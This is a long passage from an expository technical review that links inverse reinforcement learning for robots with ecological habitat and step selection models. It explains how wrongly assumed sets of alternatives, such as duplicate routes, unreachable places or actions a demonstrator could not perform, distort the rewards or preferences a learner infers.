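A good q favours trajectories with high reward, but the robot doesn't know the reward at the start. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) therefore alternates between updating its estimate of the reward and shifting the sampling policy towards trajectories with high estimated reward. It represents the reward with a neural network and adds the demonstrations to the sample. Michelot and colleagues likewise include each observed location among their integration points, because this lowers bias when there are few integration points.

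Later adversarial methods train a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour, while the robot learns to make them harder to distinguish. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Fu, Luo and Levine use a classifier of the form exp(f)/(exp(f) + π), where f is a learned score from which they recover the reward and π is the probability of the action under the robot's policy. This is close to an ecologist's logistic regression on used and available points. The formula must include π because the robot's policy is deliberately uneven, whereas an ecologist who samples the map evenly can let the intercept absorb the constant sampling density.

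Importance weights can only reweight trajectories that the sampler sometimes produces. If a robot's sampling policy never goes through a doorway, no weight can restore the routes on the other side, and the robot will learn as if they had not been available. Drawing more samples from the same policy won't reveal that these routes are missing, because the estimate can converge without them.

### Near-identical options

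Even if a robot computes the sum exactly over a correct list of routes, the number of similar routes on the list can distort what it learns. A person walking around a table can pass on the left, by one route, or on the right, by any of 50 routes that differ by a few millimetres. If all 51 are equally good, the Boltzmann model predicts that the person will go right 98% of the time. If the person goes left half the time, a robot with λ = 1 will infer that the left route is worth ln 50, or about 3.9, more units of reward than each route on the right.

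Weighting each type of alternative by how many there are is often reasonable for an elk. Fifty hectares of forest offer more places to stand than one hectare, so an indifferent elk should be found there more often. But a person deciding how to walk around a table is probably choosing between left and right. If the alternatives include fifty paths to the right, that number comes from how finely the designer divided the space.

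*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) changes the weights to account for this. The probability of a trajectory becomes

P(τ) ∝ exp(r(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

where s(τ, τ′) measures how similar two trajectories are and the sum runs over all the alternatives, including τ itself. If s is 1 for near-copies and 0 otherwise, each of the fifty routes on the right is divided by 50. Together they count as one route, and the model predicts an even split between left and right.

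Bobu and colleagues first compared the models in a user study, where theirs explained people's choices better than the Boltzmann model did. They then tested reward inference in toy environments and found that it was more accurate with their model. Finally, they applied their model to people's demonstrations on a robot arm with seven joints. The toy environments are the cleaner test of inference because the true reward is known, whereas nobody can observe a real demonstrator's reward directly. The method requires the designer to decide what counts as similar. Two routes a few centimetres apart might count as duplicates in an empty room but as very different beside a hot stove.

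Duplicates can also affect learning from comparisons, even though each comparison has only two options and copies add no terms to its normalising sum. A dataset with many versions of one answer may contain many comparisons involving those versions, and these comparisons then have more influence on the fitted reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes that adding near-duplicate answers should not change the learned reward much. It proves that the standard method, regularised maximum likelihood, fails this requirement, and that a version that weights answers by their similarity to others meets it.

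Whether a designer should want this property depends on why the duplicates are there. If someone generated fifty versions of an answer because it was easy, their number is irrelevant to what people want. But if the dataset contains fifty similar answers because users often need that kind, a designer who wants the reward to be most accurate in common situations has a reason to count all fifty.

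## Restricting alternatives to what could be reached

Even if an analyst draws thousands of background points evenly across an elk's home range, most can be places the elk had no chance of reaching. If an elk moves at no more than 1.5 metres per second and its collar records a position every 15 minutes, it can travel at most 1,350 metres between records. A meadow 5 km away was therefore not an alternative to the place it went next. Everything it could have reached lies within a circle of less than 6 km², a small part of a home range of, say, 100 km².

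A habitat-selection function fitted to the whole range treats all 100 km² as open to the elk at every moment. Matthiopoulos, Fieberg and colleagues (2020), in *Within Reach?*, call this the "equal accessibility" assumption. It makes distant habitats look avoided when in fact the animal could not reach them, and it makes habitats near the animal's path look preferred because they made up most of what it could reach. Couto, Bouchet and colleagues, in *Modelling habitat selection using tracking data from central place foraging species*, call these errors false avoidance and false preference.

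### Comparing each step with other steps

*Step-selection analysis* replaces the single available domain with a new one for every movement. A step is the straight line between two successive recorded positions. From the start of each observed step, the analyst draws other steps the animal might have taken, using a movement kernel, the distribution of places it would reach next if it had no habitat preferences. The analyst then compares the habitat where the animal went with the habitat at the ends of the drawn steps. If φ(y | x) is the kernel, the probability of moving from x to y is

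P(y | x) = φ(y | x) · w(y) / Σ φ(z | x) · w(z)

This is the use-availability formula with the kernel in place of availability. The two formulas are the same if the kernel is so wide that the animal could reach every point in the study area equally easily in one step.

To estimate the selection coefficients, ecologists use *conditional logistic regression*. For an observed step with features x₀ and m drawn steps with features x₁ to xₘ, it gives the observed step the probability

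exp(βx₀) / [exp(βx₀) + exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₘ)]

and the best-fitting β maximises the product of these probabilities over the whole track. The kernel has dropped out because the analyst drew the alternatives from it, so the easier steps are already more numerous. In the language of reward learning, each step is a Boltzmann choice with its own choice set.

### When preference has already shaped the movement

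The method needs a kernel from which to draw alternatives. Analysts originally used the step lengths and turning angles observed in the animal's own track, but these already reflect its preferences. For example, an elk that lingers in good meadow takes shorter steps than it would on uniform land.

Suppose an elk stands at the edge of a meadow, and meadow makes up 80% of the nearby places it could reach in one step and 20% of the more distant ones. Without preferences, it would take near and distant steps equally often, so half of what is available would be meadow. If it selects meadow four times as strongly as forest, 80% of its steps will end in meadow and 68% will be near. An analyst who draws alternatives in the observed proportions, 68% near and 32% distant, will calculate that 61% of the available land is meadow and that the elk selects it only 2.6 times as strongly as forest. This estimate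 is too low because the analyst attributes the extra near steps to a limit on how far the elk walks, when they result from its preference for meadow.

Avgar, Potts and colleagues (2015), in *Integrated step selection analysis*, correct this by estimating movement and selection together. The analyst still draws alternatives from the observed distribution, but adds movement variables to the regression alongside the habitat variables. Their coefficients measure how far the observed distribution departs from the habitat-free kernel. Suppose the observed step lengths follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of lopsided curves, with shape k and scale s. The analyst adds the step length l and its logarithm, so each step's score becomes

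exp(βx + b₁ · l + b₂ · ln l)

and the habitat-free kernel has shape k + b₂ and scale 1/(1/s − b₁). If k is 1, s is 200 metres, b₁ is 0.00167 per metre and b₂ is zero, the average step on uniform land would be about 300 metres instead of the observed 200. In the example of the elk at the meadow's edge, adding a variable for distance recovers the fourfold selection exactly.

Avgar and his co-authors tested the method on simulated animals moving from cell to cell across a hexagonal grid. The landscapes ranged from ones where habitat quality was random in every cell to ones with broad patches of similar quality. At each of five patch sizes, they simulated 1,000 tracks, kept every 100th position, and fitted a range-level selection function and ten versions of step selection. When they compared how well the ten versions fit, they found support for only four, all of which included step length, its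 logarithm and the habitat at the end of the step. Adding step length raised the estimated selection, as expected from the elk example, but the effect was fairly weak and shrank as the patches grew.

None of the methods recovered the selection strength of 1 used to simulate the animals. Range-level estimates rose from about 1.6 to 2 as patch size increased. Step-level estimates were also well above 1, but varied much less from track to track. Avgar and colleagues don't count this as bias, because a track recorded once every 100 moves shows the accumulated result of many small choices.

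For predictions of where the animals would be in the long run, the range-level function scored 0.98 to 0.99 on a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, while the integrated models that included the habitat at the end of the step scored 0.84 to 0.98. For short-run predictions, the range-level function scored as low as 0.69, while these integrated models scored about 0.89 or above. The researchers knew exactly which area was available, which field ecologists seldom do, and this gave the range-level function an advantage.

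In *Analyzing animal movement using deep learning*, Fronville, Pichler and colleagues (2026) merge movement with selection further by replacing the kernel and the selection function with one neural network that scores each possible step. The analyst still draws alternative steps and uses the same likelihood, so the method doesn't change which places count as available. The network can learn, for instance, that wild boar move differently in different kinds of land cover, without the analyst specifying this beforehand. However, one score now covers both what the animal could do and what it wanted, which makes preferences harder to infer. Researchers can extract the average effect of each variable afterwards, but a low score for a long uphill step might mean that the animal dislikes ridges or that climbing tires it.

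### Reach and the layout of the land

A limit on movement matters more in some landscapes than in others. In a fine mosaic, an elk can find every habitat within a few hundred metres. Where habitats form large blocks, most of what it can reach resembles the place where it is standing. *Within Reach?* expresses this as a formula for the availability of habitat x to an animal now in habitat z:

f(x | z) = (1/C) ∫ g(x | z, r) · h(r) dr

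Here g is the chance that a place at distance r from habitat z is habitat x, h(r) is the chance that the animal travels that distance, and C makes the availabilities add up to one.

Suppose meadow covers 10% of a landscape in large patches. Starting from a point in meadow, a place 100 metres away is also meadow 80% of the time, a place 500 metres away 40% of the time, and a place 2 km away 10% of the time. If 70% of an elk's moves are 100 metres long and 30% are 500 metres, meadow makes up 68% of the habitat available to it from that point. If 10% of its moves are 100 metres long, 30% are 500 metres and 60% are 2 km, meadow makes up 26%. A range-level analysis would assume 10% in both cases.

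Matthiopoulos and his co-authors tested the formula on harbour seals tracked off the northern coast of the Netherlands, using water depth and seabed silt content as the habitat variables. They compared it with ordinary step selection, drawing 200 locations for each step. When they took the formula's statistics from the waters around the tracks, the two methods produced similar maps and overlapping confidence regions for the coefficients. When they took the statistics from a strip of sea outside the tracked area, the results differed more, but the estimates were still plausible. The formula is therefore useful mainly where no detailed map exists, for example when a tag measures water temperature only at the animal's own position.

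In the seal analysis, the researchers set the width of the kernel from the observed step lengths, which the seals' preferences may have shortened. Integrated step selection was designed to remove this weakness. Matthiopoulos and colleagues leave estimating movement and preference simultaneously to future work.

### Animals that have to go home

Animals that return repeatedly to a nest or den, known as *central-place foragers*, cross some habitats only to reach others. Suppose the birds in a seabird colony on a straight coast feed up to 25 km away. The water within 5 km of the colony makes up 4% of that area. A bird flying at 40 km/h crosses it in seven and a half minutes each way, so the two crossings take up 8% of a three-hour trip. An analyst who treats the whole area as equally accessible will find that the birds select this water about twice as strongly as the rest, even if they never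 feed there.

Couto, Bouchet and their co-authors studied the problem with 1,000 simulated seabirds that moved like black-legged kittiwakes. Each bird made 25 trips, travelling out, searching, foraging and returning. Suitable and unsuitable habitat alternated in a chequerboard of 2.5 km squares, so neither was systematically closer to the colony. The researchers varied the strength of the birds' true preference and ran the same comparison for birds that did not have to return. They conclude that commuting can inflate the apparent importance of habitats the birds only cross, and that models give more reliable estimates when they account for how movement limits where the birds can go.

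Those models multiply the selection function by a kernel that depends on the animal's last position, the time elapsed and how it moves. The kernel can include a pull towards the nest. Recalculating it for every recorded position takes a lot of computation, so one version adds up the kernels over the whole track into a single map of accessibility. Such a map would show the water beside the colony as very easy to reach, so the birds would need to use it even more heavily before the analyst inferred a preference.

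The pull towards the nest explains why the birds keep flying over the same water, but not why the nest is there. If the colony formed there because the fishing was good, the kernel already includes part of the birds' preference for those waters.

### What a short reach leaves out

Restricting the alternatives to the next step removes places the animal couldn't reach, but it also removes any decision that takes longer than a step to carry out. An elk walking 20 km to its winter range spends most of the journey choosing between patches of forest. The winter range is one of the alternatives only when the elk is within 1,350 metres of it.

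That distance depends on the collar's settings as much as on the elk. If the collar recorded a position every four hours, an elk with the same top speed could travel 21.6 km between recordings, and the winter range would be among the alternatives from the start. Gerber and colleagues advise researchers to choose spatial and temporal scales that suit their question, and to consider how often the collar needs to record before collecting any data. Using the track of a single ringed seal, Florko and colleagues found that the areas identified as important differed between a range-level model, a step-level model and a model of the seal's behavioural states.

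Even an animal that follows one fixed rule will have different coefficients at the two levels. Michelot, Blackwell and Matthiopoulos (2017), in *Linking resource selection and step selection models for habitat preferences in animals*, explain this with a result from Barnett and Moorcroft. If an animal follows the step-selection rule with a symmetric kernel for long enough, the share of time it spends at x settles at

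π(x) ∝ w(x) · Σ φ(y | x) · w(y)

The sum is the average attractiveness of everything within reach of x. In the middle of a large meadow, everything within reach is meadow, so the sum is about w(x), and long-run use is proportional to w(x) squared. If an elk selects meadow three times as strongly as forest at each step, its long-run density of use will be nine times as high in meadow as in forest. If the patches are small compared with a step, the sum is nearly the same everywhere and both analyses give a ratio of three. The simulations of integrated step selection show the same pattern, with the exponent rising from about 1.4 to 2 as the patches grew.

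A conservation agency that took the threefold figure from a step-selection study and mapped it directly would therefore underestimate how much elk concentrate in large meadows. To predict use from step-level coefficients, analysts can simulate long tracks from the fitted model. Michelot, Blackwell and Matthiopoulos instead propose a movement rule for which the two sets of coefficients agree. It works in two stages:

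1. Pick a random point c within a distance r of the animal.
2. Move the animal to a place within r of c, with probability proportional to w.

The rule comes from *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of methods that sample from a chosen distribution by taking random steps. A simpler rule would centre the circle on the animal, but the animal would then spend too much time in rich areas. The intermediate point c, which has no biological meaning, ensures that in the long run the animal moves from any place A to any place B as often as from B to A. This keeps its use of each place exactly proportional to w.

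They tested the model on one simulated track of 3,000 positions. The estimated coefficients were −0.86 and 4.15 (true values −1 and 4), and the estimated r was 2.00 (true value 2). This is a fairly easy test, because the track was simulated with the same rule that the model assumes.

Michelot, Blackwell and colleagues (2018), in *Inference in MCMC step selection models*, applied the approach to a plains zebra in Hwange National Park, Zimbabwe, using about 7,000 positions recorded at half-hour intervals. The model estimates the zebra's reach from the track, so the analyst doesn't have to set it in advance. In the version that best matched the zebra's step lengths, r varied from step to step and averaged 0.22 km. A simpler version produced too few very short and very long steps. The researchers describe the habitat estimates from the two versions as very similar, and both ranked grassland first.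 But the zebra selected grassland about 15 times as strongly as woodland in the simpler version and about 10 times as strongly in the other, so the assumed form of movement changed the estimated strength of that preference by about a third.

These models use a single distance for both how far the zebra can travel and how far it can perceive. A zebra might see a plain that it couldn't reach in half an hour, or fail to notice grass 200 metres away behind a thicket. The grass would be in its choice set but not its consideration set. In 2018 the researchers knew of only one step-selection model, for woodland caribou, that estimated movement and perception separately.

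### Inverse reinforcement learning on animals

Inverse reinforcement learning can bring distant goals back into the analysis, because the value of a move includes what it leads to. Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, use a version in which an animal moves from state i to state j with probability

P(j | i) = p̄(j | i) · exp(−v(j)) / Σ p̄(k | i) · exp(−v(k))

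The *passive dynamics* p̄ describe how the animal would move if it had nothing to gain or lose. The *cost-to-go* v(j) is the total cost the animal can expect from state j onwards. The formula has the same form as step selection, with p̄ as the movement kernel and exp(−v) as the selection function.

For example, forest close to an elk's winter range has a low cost-to-go even if the elk gains nothing from the forest itself. Once the passive dynamics are known, a further calculation separates each state's immediate cost from the costs that follow.

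Schafer and her co-authors applied the model to films of 26 trials in which groups of ten guppies crossed a tank towards shelter in a shaded corner. They described each fish's state by two angles, one between its heading and the group's average heading and the other between its heading and the direction of the shelter. The estimated costs suggest that the guppies valued moving with the group more than heading for shelter.

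The passive dynamics were an assumption, so the researchers tried two versions. One made every change of state equally likely, and the other was a random walk with a standard deviation of 90°. The results were similar, but both versions allow a fish to turn sharply in the tenth of a second between frames. A tighter limit on turning might have changed the results more.

Schafer and colleagues note some of the links to ecology themselves. They compare the relative costs they can estimate to the relative selection probabilities in habitat studies. For free-ranging animals, they suggest using ecologists' movement models for the passive dynamics and estimating the dynamics jointly with the costs. Integrated step selection already does something similar, but only one step ahead.

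Cobb, Markham and Roberts (2017), in *Learning from lions*, make a stronger assumption about movement. In their model, a lion accelerates up the slope of a utility surface, much as gravity accelerates a ball down a hill. They fitted it to 200 satellite positions of one lion in southern Zimbabwe, recorded over less than 12 days. The attractive areas they inferred coincided with the two waterholes the lion visited most, although they hadn't given the model any waterhole locations. This is a useful outside check, but it covers only one animal and two places. The model has no term for obstacles, so a turn forced by a fence would have counted as evidence about what the lion wanted.

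### What a person was able to demonstrate

Human demonstrations have similar limits. Someone in a wheelchair who is teaching a kitchen robot may put every plate on the lowest of three shelves because the others are too high. A robot that counts all three shelves as options will infer that the person prefers low shelves and will use them too, even though the robot can reach the top one. Time, skill and the interface also restrict the options. If a joystick moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time, every demonstrated path will be a series of right-angled steps, and a robot that assumes the person could have moved the arm diagonally may infer that they prefer right angles.

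The counterpart of the movement kernel would be a description of how this person, with this joystick and this much time, would behave if they didn't care about the outcome. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning can represent this with its baseline policy b(τ). The ecological work suggests that estimating the baseline from the person's own past behaviour would make the robot underestimate their preferences, because that behaviour already reflects what the person likes. For the same reason, the analyst who drew alternatives from the elk's observed steps found 2.6 instead of 4.

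Estimating the baseline and the reward together is harder for people than for elk. Because the model multiplies b by the exponential of the reward, doubling b for one path and lowering its reward by ln 2 changes none of the predictions, so separating ability from desire requires assumptions beyond the demonstrations. Ecologists can separate them because they assume that the kernel depends mainly on distance and direction, while selection depends on habitat, and the same step length leads an animal to meadow on one occasion and forest on another. A person's limits and preferences usually depend on some of the same features. For example, the height of a shelf determines whether a person can reach it, and they may also prefer a particular height.

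One way to separate them is to change the goal while the person's abilities stay the same. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply this to people's beliefs about how a system responds to their actions. They assume that a person who seems to act badly may be acting sensibly on a mistaken idea of what the controls do. Their method first estimates those beliefs from tasks with known goals, then uses them to infer what the person wants in a new task. They tested it in simulation and with 12 participants.

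The kitchen robot could run a similar test by asking the person to put a plate on the top shelf. If they can't, their earlier choices don't show whether they would like plates kept there. If they can do it easily, those choices are better evidence that they prefer the lowest shelf. Without a task that requires the top shelf, watching them put another hundred plates on the lowest one would not show whether they prefer it or can't reach the top.

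## What happens when a robot assumes the wrong alternatives

The kitchen robot that counts the top shelf as an option has too many alternatives on its list. A robot's list can also leave out things the person could have done, because the designer didn't think of them, or it can have both errors at once. Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from each kind of error. Most of their wrong lists did little harm on average, but one kind sometimes led the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

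### Five kinds of mismatch

They sort the errors in two ways. The robot's list can omit some of the person's options, add options the person didn't have, or do both, so that the lists only partly overlap. They also sort the errors by whether the person could have chosen the best option across both lists, judged by the person's true reward.

This gives five classes rather than six, because if everything on the robot's list was open to the person, the best option must have been open too. Freedman and her co-authors leave out cases where the person does something not on the robot's list, because the robot would detect at once that its list was wrong and could fall back on some safe behaviour.

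The main experiment used four simulated grids of 20 × 20 squares. Each square has a lava value between 0 and 1, and the bottom-right square is the goal. A path starts at the top left and ends at the goal or after 35 steps. Its reward is a weighted sum of the lava it crosses, whether it reaches the goal, and the number of steps. The robot is given the weight on the goal and must infer the other two from a demonstration.

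For each grid, the researchers built a master list of every path that would be best under at least one possible reward. They drew the person's list and the robot's list at random from this master list. They drew six pairs per grid for each class, which gave 24 cases per class. A simulated person demonstrated the best path on their own list. The robot then applied the Boltzmann formula twice, once with the person's list and once with the wrong one.

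The researchers compared the two beliefs on two measures. *Entropy change* is the entropy (spread) of the belief from the true list minus the entropy of the belief from the wrong list. A positive value means the wrong list made the robot overconfident. *Regret* is the true reward the robot loses by acting on the belief from the wrong list instead of the belief from the true list. Regret can be negative because a single demonstration is limited evidence, and a wrong list sometimes moves the robot closer to the truth by luck.

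| Class | Robot's list | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too short | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Too long | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Overlapping | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Too long | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Overlapping | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong list often made no difference to the robot's performance. The high average in class B3 comes from a few very large losses. The largest, 24.7, accounts for half of the class's total, and the standard error of the mean is about 1.3. In A3 and B2, which each differ from B3 in one respect, no loss exceeded 1.64. Very large losses can happen in B3, but 24 cases are too few to estimate how often.

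Lists that were too short also tended to make the robot overconfident, with an average entropy change of +0.26. Lists that were too long but included the best option the person had tended to make it underconfident, with an average change of −0.26.

### How a robot infers the opposite

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the worst class with a person who has only two paths, both long and with a lot of lava. The person dislikes lava and long walks, and picks the path with slightly less lava. The robot's list of alternatives contains that path and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the path the person rejected. The chosen path is the longest on the list and has the most lava, so the robot infers that the person wants to walk as far and through as much lava as possible.

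When the robot's list also included the rejected path, the robot correctly inferred that the person dislikes lava. But the list contained shorter paths with the same amount of lava as the chosen one, so the robot wrongly concluded that the person likes long paths.

A smaller example shows how much each kind of list matters. A person can cross either three squares of lava or four, and crosses three. The robot considers two hypotheses equally likely: each square of lava costs the person one unit of reward, or each square gives them one. With λ = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives these results:

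| Paths the robot assumes the person had (squares of lava) | Robot's confidence that the person dislikes lava |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 (correct) | 73% |
| 3 only | 50% |
| 0, 1, 3 and 4 | 12% |
| 0, 1 and 3 | 4% |

Adding the rejected path to the last list raises the robot's confidence in the person's true preference only from 4% to 12%. As with habitat-selection coefficients, the sign of the inferred preference depends on whether the choice has more or less of the feature than the assumed alternatives have on average. The listed paths cross 0, 1, 3 and 4 lava squares, an average of 2, so a person who crosses three still appears to be seeking lava. To correct the sign, the designer has to remove the paths the person never had.

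### A person who only thinks of paths to the goal

The researchers acknowledge that real people's limitations aren't random, so they built a fifth grid around a plausible limitation. In this grid, the person considers only paths that end at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean "where it ends". The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so its list of paths includes one that avoids the lava altogether and never reaches the goal.

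The person doesn't think of the lava-free path and demonstrates a long route through some lava. The robot assumes they considered that path and rejected it. Its belief was badly wrong, with a regret of 0.666, even though its list of paths differed from the person's by only one. The robot acted badly despite being less confident than it would have been with the correct list (entropy change −0.614).

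### When the errors cancel

Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, wrong lists do no harm on average. Let R(C, c) be the true reward the robot earns after seeing choice c and interpreting it with list C. If the person's list is C₁ and the robot's is C₂,

regret = R(C₁, c) − R(C₂, c)

If the person would make the same choice c from either list, swapping the lists changes the regret to R(C₂, c) − R(C₁, c), which is the same number with the opposite sign. If each pair of lists is also exactly as likely as the swapped pair, the losses and gains cancel and the expected regret is zero.

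Both conditions are restrictive. The person has to make the same choice from either list, which rules out cases where they would have preferred an option that was unavailable to them. The errors also have to be equally likely in both directions, but a designer who lists everything a robot arm can do will nearly always have a longer list than the person holding the joystick. Even when expected regret is zero, individual losses can be large if equally large gains balance them.

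The theorem also weakens one piece of the paper's advice. Freedman and her co-authors suggest erring towards a long list of alternatives, partly because regret tended to be negative in class A2. But the average there was only −0.04, with a standard error of 0.10, and the A1 and A2 results are exact mirror images, so A2's small advantage and A1's small disadvantage are the same finding. Their other, better reason is that a long list is less likely to omit something the person could have done, which makes the disastrous B3 cases rarer.

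### Allowing for what people can't demonstrate

A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may want it to carry a cup of coffee upright but be unable to stop the cup from tilting. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) argue in *I Know What You Meant* that the robot should then err towards a short list of alternatives. If the list includes every path the arm can take, the person's demonstration spills more coffee than most of the alternatives, so the robot infers that the person wants to spill it.

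Their proofs assume a perfectly rational person, who always picks the best option available. Each possible reward then gives the demonstration a probability of 1 if it is the best path on the robot's list under that reward, and 0 if it isn't. Lengthening the list adds competitors, so fewer rewards remain possible and the robot becomes more confident. Shortening it has the reverse effect. (Strictly, the result about confidence also requires all rewards to be equally likely at the start.)

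If the robot's list of alternatives is too long, it may contain a path the person couldn't perform but would have preferred. The robot then gives the true reward a probability of 0 and can become certain of a wrong one. The robot can't rule out the true reward if its list is too short, because the best of all the person's options is also the best of any smaller set that contains it. At worst, the list contains only the demonstration, and the robot learns nothing.

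The robot could wait for the person to reveal the rest of their options, but people try to give good demonstrations when teaching, so they may rarely show the worse ones. Suppose a person can only tilt the cup, which is worth 1, or flip it over, which is worth 0, and λ is 5. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations.

The method therefore generates alternatives from the demonstrations. It adds small random deformations to the path, as if the person's hand had slipped. It also searches for nearby paths that the person could have produced with less joystick input or fewer changes to it. The robot treats these paths and the demonstrations as the person's choice set. Someone who took less care would probably have spilled more coffee, so compared with these alternatives, the demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup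 upright.

They tested this in four simulations, each of which limited what a simulated person could see or do. In one, the person could see lava only when it was close. In two others, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, the person couldn't change the controls quickly. In the last, the person had to steer three cars but could control only one at a time. Across various levels of simulated rationality, robots that assumed the person could do anything were overconfident, and robots that used generated lists of options were more cautious than a robot that knew the true choice set.

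For the user study, ten students at Virginia Tech steered a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. They gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks:

- dropping rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, which required rotating the arm, although the joystick controlled only its position
- stacking a marker precisely while the system added noise to the arm's movements
- carrying coffee when moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup.

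The researchers compared their method with one that assumed the person could demonstrate anything and one that generated only the noisy deformations. Their method estimated the reward weights more accurately and had lower regret. The students also rated it significantly higher than both other methods in a survey (p < 0.01).

In all three tasks, the students could not do exactly what they wanted, which is the situation the method was designed for. The study therefore doesn't show how much a short list of alternatives hinders the robot's learning when the demonstrator is capable. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the method has settings that may need tuning for each environment.

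### Why the papers disagree about confidence

The two 2020 papers contradict each other on how the length of the robot's list of alternatives affects its confidence. In the grid experiment, short lists tended to make the robot overconfident and long ones tended to make it underconfident. The propositions and simulations in *I Know What You Meant* show the opposite.

The lava example suggests an explanation. If the person has a second path across three squares, their actual options cross 3, 3 and 4 squares of lava. With the correct list, the robot is 67% confident that the person dislikes lava. Its confidence rises to 73% if its list leaves out the second three-square path, and falls to 50% if the list leaves out the four-square path instead. Omitting one path can therefore make the robot overconfident or underconfident, depending on which path is missing.

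A path as good as the chosen one lowers the robot's confidence because, under the Boltzmann model, a person who dislikes lava would take that other path half the time. This effect weakens as λ grows. At λ = 5, the robot is 98.7% confident with the correct list and 99.3% confident when the list omits the second path. The effect disappears when the person is perfectly rational and no two paths are tied, which is why it doesn't appear in the proofs.

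How each team built its lists fits this explanation. Freedman and colleagues drew from paths that were all sensible under some reward, so a short list would often lack paths nearly as good as the chosen one. Jonnavittula and Losey mostly listed paths close to the demonstration and left out the distant, better paths that made the other robot so confident. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, but an experiment could do so by removing nearly equal paths and clearly different paths separately, at several values of λ.

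### Which error does more harm

The papers agree more about harm than their advice suggests. In the coffee task, a robot that lists every possible path includes an upright one the person couldn't perform. This puts the robot in class B2, which had a mean regret of 0.23 in the grid experiment. A robot with a short list leaves out the upright path, so the best path on its list is one the person could perform. This puts it in class A1, which had a mean regret of 0.04. For people with limited control, the grid results therefore lean towards the short list, though the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors.

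The main reason for the advice to use a long list is the danger of class B3, where the robot's list includes a better path that the person didn't have and omits others that the person did have. A designer can avoid B3 by adding options until the list covers everything the person could do, or by removing options until it contains nothing the person couldn't do.

Lengthening is easier to get right because the set of everything the arm can do must include everything a person can do with it. A generated list may not. For example, a random deformation might hold the cup straighter than the person could, so the list would include a path that is impossible for the person while still missing many possible ones.

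The short list of alternatives has the better worst case, since learning nothing is better than becoming certain of something false. But a robot that has learned nothing still has to act on its starting assumptions, which may be poor. If demonstrators can usually do what they want, a short list throws away information to guard against a rare problem.

It therefore matters more whether the person could have done what they most wanted. If they could, a long list of alternatives is fairly safe. If they couldn't, a long list can make their limitations look like preferences, so a short one is better. The designer needs some evidence of the person's abilities to know which case applies.

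### Wrong models of behaviour in general

A robot's model of a person can be wrong because it assumes the wrong choice set. Theorists have also asked how accurate models of people need to be in general.

If the robot assumes the wrong rationality parameter but is otherwise right, the error is mild, because it infers the true reward multiplied by a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the square of the relative error in that parameter. Assuming the wrong list of alternatives can be more serious. In the lava example with paths of 0, 1 and 3 squares, the robot infers that the person likes lava for every positive value of λ.

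Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a pessimistic result and a more hopeful one. The pessimistic result is that in tasks with continuous actions, for any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing the model's probabilities at exactly the demonstrated actions, a mismatch the researchers consider unlikely in practice.

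Their hopeful result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards strongly enough as the reward weights vary. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the weights is at most a constant times the *divergence* between the person's behaviour and the model, which measures how badly the model predicts what the person does. In data from ten people playing a lunar landing game, the reward error fell as the researchers moved the model closer to the players' behaviour.

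Applied to choice sets, this divergence treats the two kinds of error very differently. If the list leaves out something the person sometimes does, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no protection. If the list is too long but the Boltzmann model is otherwise right, the divergence for a single choice works out as

ln(1 / (1 − m))

where m is the probability that the model gives to options the person didn't have. If those options are unattractive and m is 1%, the divergence is about 0.01. With the list of 0, 1, 3 and 4 squares, a robot that knew the person disliked lava would expect them to take one of the two unavailable paths 95% of the time, and the divergence is 3.0. Extra options are therefore nearly harmless when the person wouldn't have wanted them, which fits the low regret in class A2.

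Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a compatible conclusion by another route in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a robot that has unlimited data and models the person as a Boltzmann chooser, which the person may not be. The robot will learn a reward with the right optimal behaviour if and only if the person takes the best actions most often. Someone who can't perform the best action can't meet this condition, so more demonstrations won't help a robot that assumes they can.

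They also show that the standard models have no general protection against even small errors about how actions lead to outcomes. For some rewards, the inferred reward can end up at least halfway along their scale from identical to opposite. Such errors matter for choice sets because they change which paths the robot thinks a person could produce. A robot that doesn't know that moving the joystick sideways tilts the cup will count sideways paths that keep the cup level as available.

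Hong and colleagues had derived a reassuring bound for the same kind of error, but their bound is on the distance between reward weights. Skalse and Abate object that rewards with similar weights can lead to opposite behaviour. A reward of +0.01 per square of lava is close to −0.01, but the positive reward sends the robot into the lava and the negative one keeps it out. Skalse and Abate's result is a worst case over all possible rewards, so it rules out a guarantee that errors will be small but doesn't show that large errors are common.

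### Evidence since 2020

The 2020 experiments are early evidence from simulated people in toy grids and ten students with one robot arm. Researchers still commonly assume a long list of alternatives. Larian and colleagues, for example, treat a highly rational person's demonstrated path as preferred to any alternative trajectory, without accounting for what the person was able to do.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) examines a related error, which can arise when drivers overlook parts of a scene. On the paper's simulated road, ice makes a car slip sideways 40% of the time, and a driver who tends to overlook ice plans a route straight over it. A robot that assumes the driver noticed the ice could wrongly infer that the driver doesn't mind the risk.

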